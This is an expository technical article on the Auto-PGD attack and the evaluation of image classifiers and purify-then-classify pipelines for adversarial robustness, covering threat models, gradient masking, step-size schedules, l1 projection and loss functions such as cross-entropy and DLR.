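# Auto-PGD attacks and the testing of whole machine-learning pipelines for adversarial robustness

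## Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an algorithm that searches for small changes to an input, usually an image, that make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it for testing models whose designers claim that they resist such changes. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images in a test set that it still classifies correctly when the tester attacks every image. Much of this work concerns a single image classifier, a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. But many systems are pipelines, in which the output of one model or processing step is the input of the next. An attack that works well on a classifier can fail on a pipeline for reasons that have little to do with the pipeline's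 safety.

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a photograph could arbitrarily change a neural network's prediction. The altered images often fooled other networks too, even ones with a different number of layers or different training data.

### Threat models and the size of ε

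Write c for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct class. The classifier computes a score c_k(x) for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose that c classifies x correctly. Another image z is then an adversarial example for x if

argmax_k c_k(z) ≠ y, d(x, z) ≤ ε and z ∈ D.

Here d is a distance between images, ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the attacker may use, and D is the set of valid images, whose colour values all lie between 0 and 1. The most common choice of d is the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") distance, the largest change to any single colour value.

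An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 of the full range. A limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how such small changes can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each value stays the same. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 colour values.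 At ε = 8/255, an attacker can raise a linear model's output on these images by about 96m. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its effects on the output tend to cancel.

A threat model states what an attacker may do, and the limit ε is only part of it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that a threat model specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Capabilities depend on the setting. For example, someone who disguises malware has no reason to keep the changes small, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓ∞ limit matches real threats poorly. They defend its use because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under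 a realistic one, although success under the narrow limit does not imply success under a realistic one.

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, call everything in between "grey-box". For pipelines, the most interesting grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the model in front of it. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing based on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defender may still keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution.

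### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An attacker cannot try every permitted image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with 17 permitted settings for each, there are around 10^3780 variants. White-box attackers therefore use the model's gradient to guide the search.

The search needs a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. In training, engineers change the model's weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each colour value, and the entry states how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the method that also drives training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

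z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so that every colour value moves by the full ε, up or down. If the loss were linear in the image, no permitted change would raise it more. Neural networks are only roughly linear, and over a distance of ε the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

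x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) ).

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region after every step. For the ℓ∞ distance, projection means clipping each value to its permitted range. For example, a colour value on the 0–255 scale might start at 120, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2. If the gradient's sign stays positive, the first four steps raise the value to 128. The fifth takes it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. PGD keeps α fixed, whereas APGD adjusts it during the search.

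In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, released in 2017 and published at a conference in 2018, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues did much to make PGD, an existing multi-step attack, the standard. They argued that PGD was close to the best that any attacker could do with gradients alone. For each of five images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the permitted region. The searches ended at different points, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient methods would not find much higher losses. They did not rule out isolated points of higher loss that PGD misses, and they tested only their own networks with one loss function, so their evidence could not show that PGD would work as well on other defences.

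Defenders can use the same calculation. In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and train it to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, when ε is large, a network can overfit to FGSM examples and have no resistance to PGD at all. They trained against PGD instead, and wrote the task as a problem with two levels:

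min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

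### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

The 45.8% robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% for the same network against FGSM and 50.0% against seven steps of PGD. Croce and Hein later tested a CIFAR-10 model from this work with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two variants of APGD, and the figure fell to 44.04%. It fell because the newer attacks found adversarial examples that the earlier ones had missed.

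A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, since anyone can check that the altered image is within the limit and that the model misclassifies it. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the defence, so for a model without randomness it can equal or exceed the true value but never fall below it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) make a similar point in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noting that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

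A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no permitted change to a given image alters the network's answer, which is possible for some networks. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and their attacks reduced its measured robust accuracy to 93.96%. The true value for that test set therefore lies within an unusually narrow range of 0.64 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues note that verification often takes too much computation even for modest networks, unless the network was designed to be verified, and that a proof covers only the particular images it examines. Most defences have only an upper bound, which is more useful the more thoroughly the defence has been attacked.

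### Gradient masking

Even a strong gradient attack achieves little if the model's gradients are useless. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the name gradient masking to defences that leave a model without useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist. They exposed it with an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns, trains a substitute model on those inputs and labels, and computes adversarial examples on the substitute. A digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the images produced this way after 800 queries, at a generous perturbation limit of ε = 0.3.

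One of their experiments shows gradient masking in a form of adversarial training. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples of size 0.15 and attacked it with examples of size 0.3. White-box examples, computed on the classifier itself, succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time. The attacker with less knowledge did better, which should not happen if the white-box attack is working. When they trained on examples of size 0.3 instead, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, and the gap nearly disappeared.

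Athalye and colleagues traced gradient masking to features of a defence's design. A processing step, such as rounding, may have no usable derivative. Randomness at test time may make the gradient from a single run misleading. The system may also apply a network many times over, so that the gradient shrinks towards zero or explodes as it is passed back through the repeated steps. They examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They recommend testing with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one fundamentally flawed.

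Athalye and colleagues list five signs that should make a tester suspicious: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger ε does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on ε succeeds less than 100% of the time. Other researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case of gradient masking. The objection seems right, and Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete. The signs do reveal problems, but a defence that shows none of them may still have a problem of another kind.

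### A purifier in front of a classifier

Most of these difficulties occur together in a two-part pipeline. A generative model g, the purifier, produces a cleaned version of the incoming image x, and an ordinary classifier c labels the result, so the whole system computes c(g(x)). *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known example, DiffPure. It is attractive because engineers train g without reference to any attack or classifier, so they can put it in front of an existing classifier and hope for protection against unanticipated attacks. Adversarial training, by contrast, mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training.

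DiffPure purifies images with a diffusion model, a type of model better known for generating pictures. In training, engineers add random noise to clean images in many small steps and teach a network to estimate the noise, so that a program can remove it step by step. The program generates a picture by starting this removal from pure noise. To purify a suspect image x, it first adds a moderate amount of noise, which gives √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. It then uses the network to remove the noise in stages. The added noise is intended to hide the attacker's small changes but preserve the broad shapes, so that the network can restore the detail from what it has learnt about clean images.

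Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. They do not prove that the difference vanishes while the picture is still recognisable, so the theorem does not show how well the pipeline withstands an attacker who takes g into account when choosing the changes. Too much noise also destroys the content that c needs. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a related purifier, reports that increasing the noising steps from 100 to 150 raised the accuracy of a diffusion purifier and its classifier under attack from 42.16% to 49.02%, but lowered it on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

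A tester can attack this pipeline in two ways. A classifier-only attack computes its gradient on c and then sends the finished image through g and c together. It corresponds to the grey-box attacker, and its weakness is that it optimises an image that c never receives. An end-to-end attack computes the gradient of c(g(x)) with respect to x, which requires knowledge of both parts. Carlini and colleagues regard robustness to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, and they ask testers to attack the full system. This is difficult with a diffusion purifier, because the gradient takes a lot of computation through the repeated denoising steps and the noise makes it random. Testers can use a simpler function on the backward pass (BPDA) when the gradient is hard to compute, and average over many runs (EOT) when it is random, but a poor choice of either can make a weak defence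 look strong.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Controlled comparisons run several attacks on the same model with the same number of steps. They can show which attack gives the lowest robust accuracy on that model, but not how far that figure still is above the model's true robust accuracy. Audits repeat the original tests of published defences with stronger attacks. An audit that lowers a reported figure within the original threat model conclusively refutes it. If the audit does not lower the figure, the claim has withstood another test but is still unproven.

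Mathematical analysis of the gradient through g and c holds for every pipeline that satisfies its assumptions, but whether a real purifier satisfies them has to be measured. Re-evaluations of purify-then-classify systems provide some of these measurements. When testers keep the pipeline and the limit ε fixed and change only how they compute the gradient, a drop in robust accuracy shows that the earlier way of computing it weakened the attack.

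Experiments on randomness vary the noise or the number of runs for each image. They can distinguish a system that resists an attack from one that withstood it by chance. They also matter for the definition of robust accuracy, because a randomised pipeline may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Tests on compression, audio, video and vision-language pipelines help show whether findings from small photographs hold for other inputs and other intermediate steps. A successful attack in one of these tests shows a weakness in that system, but a general claim needs the same result across systems with different designs.

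## How Auto-PGD works, and how it compares with fixed-step attacks

Croce and Hein designed APGD to correct three faults in PGD as testers commonly used it. First, PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on the size the tester picks. Second, its steps don't depend on the number of iterations available, so from the same starting point a run of 1,000 iterations begins with the same steps as a run of 100. Third, it keeps the same step size even when the loss stops rising. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small, and extremely small steps did not produce better attacks. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that a PGD attack was strong.

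*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity classifiers for tabular data, reports that PGD with the conventional step size of 0.01 was a weaker attack than FGSM, which takes only one step. That step size was the worst setting in the experiment, and PGD overtook FGSM only at steps of about 0.05 or more. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1. If the permitted limit is larger, PGD stops before it reaches the edge of the permitted region, which FGSM reaches in its single step. The paper attributes the problem to the way it rescales tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

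### The update step

APGD begins with one ordinary PGD step. Every later step has two parts:

z = Π( x_t + α_t · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + 0.75 · (z − x_t) + 0.25 · (x_t − x_(t−1)) ).

The symbols mean the same as for PGD, except that the step size α_t can change during the search. The point z is where PGD would go next. APGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, which is called momentum. The result can lie outside the permitted region, so APGD projects a second time. For limits on the ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images, APGD uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign.

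The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. Take again a colour value of 120 with a limit of 8. The range runs from 112 to 128, and the step is 16. If the gradient's sign is positive, the first step would take the value to 136, and the projection returns it to 128. If the sign then turns negative, PGD with the same step would move the value to 112, while APGD moves it to 128 − 0.75 · 16 + 0.25 · 8 = 118. Croce and Hein added momentum to keep a single gradient from completely reversing the direction of the search during these long early steps.

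After each step, the algorithm compares the new loss with the highest loss so far and stores the image if the new loss is higher. It returns the stored image at the end, so later steps can't make the result worse. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, that many attacks instead return the last image they reach, which may not be the best one.

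### Checkpoints and the shrinking step

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 22, so the algorithm halves the step size there if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss.

The 75% rule alone would miss a search that cycles, with many small rises in loss and a few large falls. The algorithm also halves the step if the highest loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint, unless it already reduced the step at that checkpoint. Whenever it halves the step, it returns to the best image so far. A shorter step explores a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the most promising image.

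The intervals between checkpoints are fractions of the budget of N iterations. Write d_j for the length of interval j. The first length is d_1 = 0.22, and each later one follows from the one before:

d_(j+1) = max( d_j − 0.03, 0.06 ).

The first interval thus takes up 22% of the budget. Each later interval is shorter by 3% of the budget, until the length reaches a minimum of 6%. Checkpoint j comes at iteration ⌈(d_1 + … + d_j) · N⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 iterations the second checkpoint is at 22 + 19 = 41, the third at 41 + 16 = 57, and the full list is 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the algorithm halves the step at every checkpoint, the step size falls as follows, with iterations counted from 0 to 99:

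| Iterations | Step size | Step size for ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–22 | 2ε | 16/255 |
| 23–41 | ε | 8/255 |
| 42–57 | ε/2 | 4/255 |
| 58–70 | ε/4 | 2/255 |
| 71–80 | ε/8 | 1/255 |
| 81–87 | ε/16 | 0.5/255 |
| 88–93 | ε/32 | 0.25/255 |
| 94–99 | ε/64 | 0.125/255 |

A halving at iteration 99 would come too late to have any effect. This is the fastest the step size can shrink, and it stays larger for longer if the search keeps making progress.

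The long first interval lets the search cross the whole permitted region before it concentrates on one part. Because the checkpoints are fractions of the budget, a larger budget lengthens this exploratory phase. A run of 100 iterations reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 22 and a run of 1,000 at iteration 220, so the two can differ from the 23rd iteration onwards. Croce and Hein call the method parameter-free because the tester chooses only N. It does have other parameters (the 2ε, both values of 0.75 and the numbers in the checkpoint formula), but they fixed these once and used them for every model.

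### APGD against PGD with a fixed step

Croce and Hein first compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on four robust networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images each. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. They gave PGD the same momentum as APGD, so momentum cannot explain the difference in results. APGD reached a higher loss at every budget and almost always a lower robust accuracy, meaning the attack was stronger. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. The experiment does not separate the effect of shrinking the step from that of returning to the best image.

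Croce and Hein's larger comparison covered 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They ran PGD in six settings, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. They ran the comparison with each of three loss functions. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest other score. Their own difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides that gap by another gap between scores. The table counts the models on which APGD did at least as well as the best of the six PGD settings. It also gives average robust accuracies for APGD and for the PGD setting that was most often the strongest, a step of ε/4 with momentum.

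| Loss | APGD at least as good as all six PGD settings | Average robust accuracy, PGD at ε/4 with momentum | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 models | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 models | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 models | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The averages differ by only one or two percentage points, and the gap is smaller on many well-trained models. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 44.81% under the best PGD setting and 44.56% under APGD, a difference of 25 images in 10,000. APGD would often add little if a tester already knew the right step size for each model.

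The best step size varies a great deal between models. PGD without momentum left a 2019 defence by Mustafa and colleagues with 17.04% robust accuracy at a step of ε/10 and 4.39% at 2ε. The smaller step worked better against a 2020 defence by Chan and colleagues, leaving 1.89% at ε/10 and 9.67% at 2ε. APGD reached 4.48% and 1.90% without tuning, within a tenth of a point of the best setting in both cases. I think this is a stronger argument for APGD than the averages, because designers often test their own defences, and a badly chosen step makes a defence look stronger than it is.

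With cross-entropy, APGD did worse than the best PGD setting on eleven models. The gap was below 0.1 percentage points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six. The best setting on all six was PGD without momentum at a step size of 2ε. A step that long sends each colour value to one end of its permitted range or the other, so the search jumps between corners of the region instead of climbing gradually. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search and suspect that these defences distort the loss so that gradual climbing fails, which is a form of gradient masking. APGD starts with the same long step but soon shortens it, which makes it less effective on these models. On most of the other models, 2ε was clearly worse than the smaller steps.

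An attack can outperform another on a model and still overestimate that model's robustness. PGD's largest lead over APGD was on a CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu, where PGD left 62.52% accuracy and APGD left 69.36%. AutoAttack, which adds other losses and other kinds of search, reduced the same model's accuracy to 36.45%.

APGD's advantage also depends on the threat model. On six models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, APGD and the best fixed setting never differed by more than 0.05 points under any of the three losses, and the fixed setting was sometimes ahead.

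### The ℓ1 version and its projection

The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) set the limit at ε = 12 for CIFAR-10, with colour values between 0 and 1. An attacker could reach this limit by moving 12 values from 0 to 1, or by moving 120 values by 0.1 each. The strongest attacks usually change only a small share of the values.

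Projection is easy for the ℓ∞ distance because the limit ε and the valid range from 0 to 1 both apply to each colour value separately, so a program can clip each value to both. An ℓ1 limit applies instead to the total change across all the values. Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD first projected the image onto the ℓ1 limit, ignoring the valid range, and then clipped the result to that range. This always gives a permitted image, but the clipping can leave part of the allowed change unused.

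Two colour values are enough to see the problem. Suppose that they start at 0.9 and 0.5, that the budget is 0.4, and that a gradient step proposes 1.5 and 0.9. The nearest point within the ℓ1 limit is (1.2, 0.6), which uses the whole budget. Clipping then cuts the 1.2 to 1.0, and the total change is only 0.2. The exact projection gives (1.0, 0.8), a total change of 0.4. It finds this point by shortening every proposed change by the same amount λ, capping each at the room available, and choosing λ so that

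Σ_i max( 0, min( |u_i − x_i| − λ, r_i ) ) = ε.

Here u is the proposed image, x is the original and r_i is the distance that value i can move before it reaches 0 or 1. In the example λ is 0.1. If the capped changes already fit within the budget, λ is zero. Croce and Hein prove that the shortcut never produces a larger total change than the exact projection and, under fairly weak conditions, produces a smaller one. The attack then cannot reach parts of the permitted region. The exact projection takes essentially the same computing time as projection onto the ℓ1 limit alone.

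The valid range also affects which way the search should move. With only an ℓ1 limit, the fastest way to raise a linear loss is to use the whole budget on the colour value with the largest gradient. But no value can change by more than 1, so a budget of 12 has to be spread out. The best valid move pushes values to 0 or 1, starting with those that have the largest gradients, until the budget runs out. For an image with random colour values, Croce and Hein calculate that this changes more than 2ε values on average, or more than 24 here.

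ℓ1-APGD therefore adjusts the number of colour values that it changes at each step as well as the step size. It starts with a fifth of them, about 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of the budget, it resets the number to two thirds of the count of values in which the best image differs from the original. If the new number is at least 95% of the old one, the algorithm divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has fallen further, the algorithm restores the full step of ε and returns to the best image. In the stronger version of the attack, the first 30% of the iterations use a limit of 3ε, the next 30% use 2ε and the last 40% use ε. The looser limits make it easier to find a good starting point, and the final image still respects the real one.

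Croce and Hein tested ℓ1-APGD on 12 CIFAR-10 models with 1,000 images. With 100 iterations, it gave a lower robust accuracy than every competing attack on 11 of them. It reduced the robust accuracy of a network from Rice and colleagues to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD that always changes the same number of values. On the remaining model, a defence with severe gradient masking, robust accuracy was 41.4% under ℓ1-APGD, 33.3% under SLIDE and 20.2% under a random search that uses no gradients.

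They also used ten steps of the attack in adversarial training, which produced the most robust model in their comparison. The ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, which relies heavily on ℓ1-APGD, left 60.3% of images correctly classified by this model, while a pool of five other attacks left 59.7%. They suspect that the model had slightly overfitted to the attack used in its training. The difference is only six images in 1,000, but it is a reason to test a model with attacks that were not used to train it.

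### Changing the loss during the search

Standard APGD uses the same loss throughout a run. Testers usually repeat its targeted version for several wrong classes, which makes it much more effective than the untargeted version but also much slower. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) try to get most of that effectiveness from one untargeted run by changing the loss as the attack proceeds.

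Their Variant A uses cross-entropy to compute a first gradient during initialisation, then DLR in the main search. Variant A+ adds a few steps between these stages. Each of these steps pushes the image away from the class that currently has the tenth-highest score. Once the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images, the attack switches to ordinary DLR. Variant B uses Variant A's losses in reverse order. The table gives robust accuracy and running time for four networks of the same design, at ε = 8/255 with 100 steps and a single restart.

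| Test data | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% (272 s) | 68.23% (276 s) | 67.44% (275 s) | 67.29% (1,938 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% (213 s) | 39.59% (216 s) | 38.94% (215 s) | 38.81% (1,241 s) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68.27% (732 s) | 66.21% (739 s) | 64.72% (742 s) | 64.02% (4,965 s) |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% (648 s) | 32.52% (647 s) | 31.40% (648 s) | 31.28% (3,294 s) |

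Variant A+ beat both untargeted versions of APGD wherever Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran them on the paper's 12 models. It never matched targeted APGD, but it came within 0.2 percentage points on every model except the SVHN one. Variant B was consistently weaker than Variant A, so the order of the losses matters.

Variant A+ took between a fifth and an eighth of the time of targeted APGD on the eight models attacked with a single restart, but more than half the time on the four attacked with five restarts. The authors also suggest replacing the DLR version in AutoAttack with a hybrid, but their figures give little support for this. When they combined each untargeted attack with targeted APGD, the choice between DLR and Variant A+ changed the result by less than 0.1 points, and not always in the hybrid's favour. The hybrids look most useful to someone who needs a quick estimate and does not have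 time to run the targeted attack.

### Stronger attacks and the limits of comparison

These comparisons do not rule out an attack stronger than APGD, and one appeared within two years. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which keeps APGD's checkpoints and rules for halving the step size but changes the direction of each step. ACG adds a multiple of the previous search direction to the current gradient. It recalculates that multiple at every step from the change in the gradient between the last two images, whereas APGD's momentum weight is constant.

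ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of 64 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The gains were modest, at most about one percentage point on the CIFAR-100 models. Five restarts against one model took about 21 minutes with ACG and 22 with APGD, so the gains did not come from extra computation. On roughly three quarters of the models, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD. Yamamura and colleagues found that ACG moved further between steps and switched more often between wrong classes, while APGD's success rate nearly stopped rising early in the search. APGD's step-size rule may therefore be sound even though its choice of direction misses some adversarial examples.

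A later refinement called ReACG, from *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), gave lower robust accuracy than APGD on about 90% of 30 models, typically by 0.4 to 0.9 points. APGD did better on some models, and each attack succeeded on images where the other failed. Running both therefore gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than running only the attack with the better average.

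Comparisons between papers are less reliable than these controlled ones. Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers test new attacks on different models, with different implementations and amounts of computation. Comparing attacks at the same number of iterations can still be unfair, because some need more passes through the network per iteration. Cinà and colleagues therefore counted every forward and backward pass and stopped each attack at the same total. They also found programming errors in five places, and found that different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results.

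The benchmark scores each attack by comparing its result on each image with the smallest successful change that any attack in the benchmark found. An attack that matches the smallest change on every image scores 1. The smallest change found is a sensible substitute for the true optimum, which nobody knows, but a new attack that finds smaller changes would lower the scores of the old ones.

A much simpler attack sometimes beats APGD. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier whose internal state starts from random values. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages APGD's gradients over 20 runs at each step, left it with 76.63% robust accuracy. When they ran PGD on an unrelated network and passed the resulting images to their classifier, robust accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attack that used no information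 about the classifier had beaten one with full access to it, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. Habibi and colleagues therefore don't treat the AutoAttack figure as a worst case, and they think stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

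## Loss functions, the AutoAttack ensemble and audits of published defences

APGD's step rule sets the size of each step, and the loss determines its direction. A good step size doesn't help if the loss has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, can lose its gradient simply because a classifier's scores are large.

### How cross-entropy fails

Researchers call a classifier's raw class scores logits and write them z_1, z_2 and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is −log p_y. Its gradient with respect to the image, as Croce and Hein write it, is

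∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i · ∇ₓz_i.

The first term lowers the correct class's score, and the others raise the wrong classes' scores, each in proportion to that class's probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the weights on the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so every term shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits (5, 3, 1), and the first class is correct. Its probability p_y is about 0.87, so the factor 1 − p_y is about 0.13. Multiplying all of the classifier's logits by 10 turns these into (50, 30, 10). Its decision on every image stays the same, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of the scores, so its robust accuracy doesn't change either. But 1 − p_y falls to about 2 in a billion.

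This affects an ℓ∞ attack only because of rounding, since the attack uses just the gradient's sign. Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits, so a probability of 1 − 0.000000002 becomes exactly 1. The first term of the gradient then disappears, and the attack stops pushing the correct class's score down. With logits of (500, 300, 100), the remaining weights would be about 10^−87 or smaller, which single precision also rounds to zero. The gradient's sign is then zero, so the attack leaves the colour value unchanged.

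Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy each time. On the original model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD achieved very little. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate result. APGD with cross-entropy has the same weakness. It left this model with 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below its 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, whereas the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 40.22%.

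### Margin and DLR losses

One remedy is a margin loss, which skips the softmax and works with the logits directly. The CW loss is one example:

CW = max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y.

The loss is positive when a wrong class has the highest score. Cross-entropy, however, can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. If the correct class has probability 0.40 and two wrong classes have 0.30 each, the classifier is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If the correct class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.55, the classifier is wrong but the cross-entropy is 0.80. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first image over the second and fail.

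The CW loss in the three-class example is −2, or −20 after the multiplication by 10. Its gradient grows with the logits and so does not vanish as they get larger. Still, the loss depends on their scale, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. Their DLR loss removes this dependence. If z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) are the three highest logits in descending order, the loss is

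DLR = −( z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) ).

For logits (5, 3, 1), the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives (50, 30, 10), and the loss is still −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10) = −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the number cancels in both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive only when it is wrong.

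The denominator also affects how the loss ranks images. The logits (5, 4, 4) and (5, 4, 1) have the same CW loss, −1, but their DLR losses are −1 and −0.25. An attack that raises DLR therefore moves towards images where only one wrong class is close to the correct one. Croce and Hein regard this as an advantage, because only one wrong class has to overtake the correct one to change the decision. In their model-by-model comparison, CW gave a robust accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR and never more than 5 points lower. On models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

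A targeted attack tries to raise the score of one chosen wrong class t. Its version of the loss is

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 ).

The fourth logit keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target is the third-ranked class. If the denominator were still z_(1) − z_(3), it would equal the numerator for a correctly classified image, and the loss would be −1 whatever the attack did. With four logits (5, 3, 1, −1) and the third class as the target, the new formula gives −(5 − 1)/(5 − 0) = −0.8, which the attack can increase.

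DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. Someone testing a two-class model, such as a detector that labels files as malware or harmless, has to use another loss.

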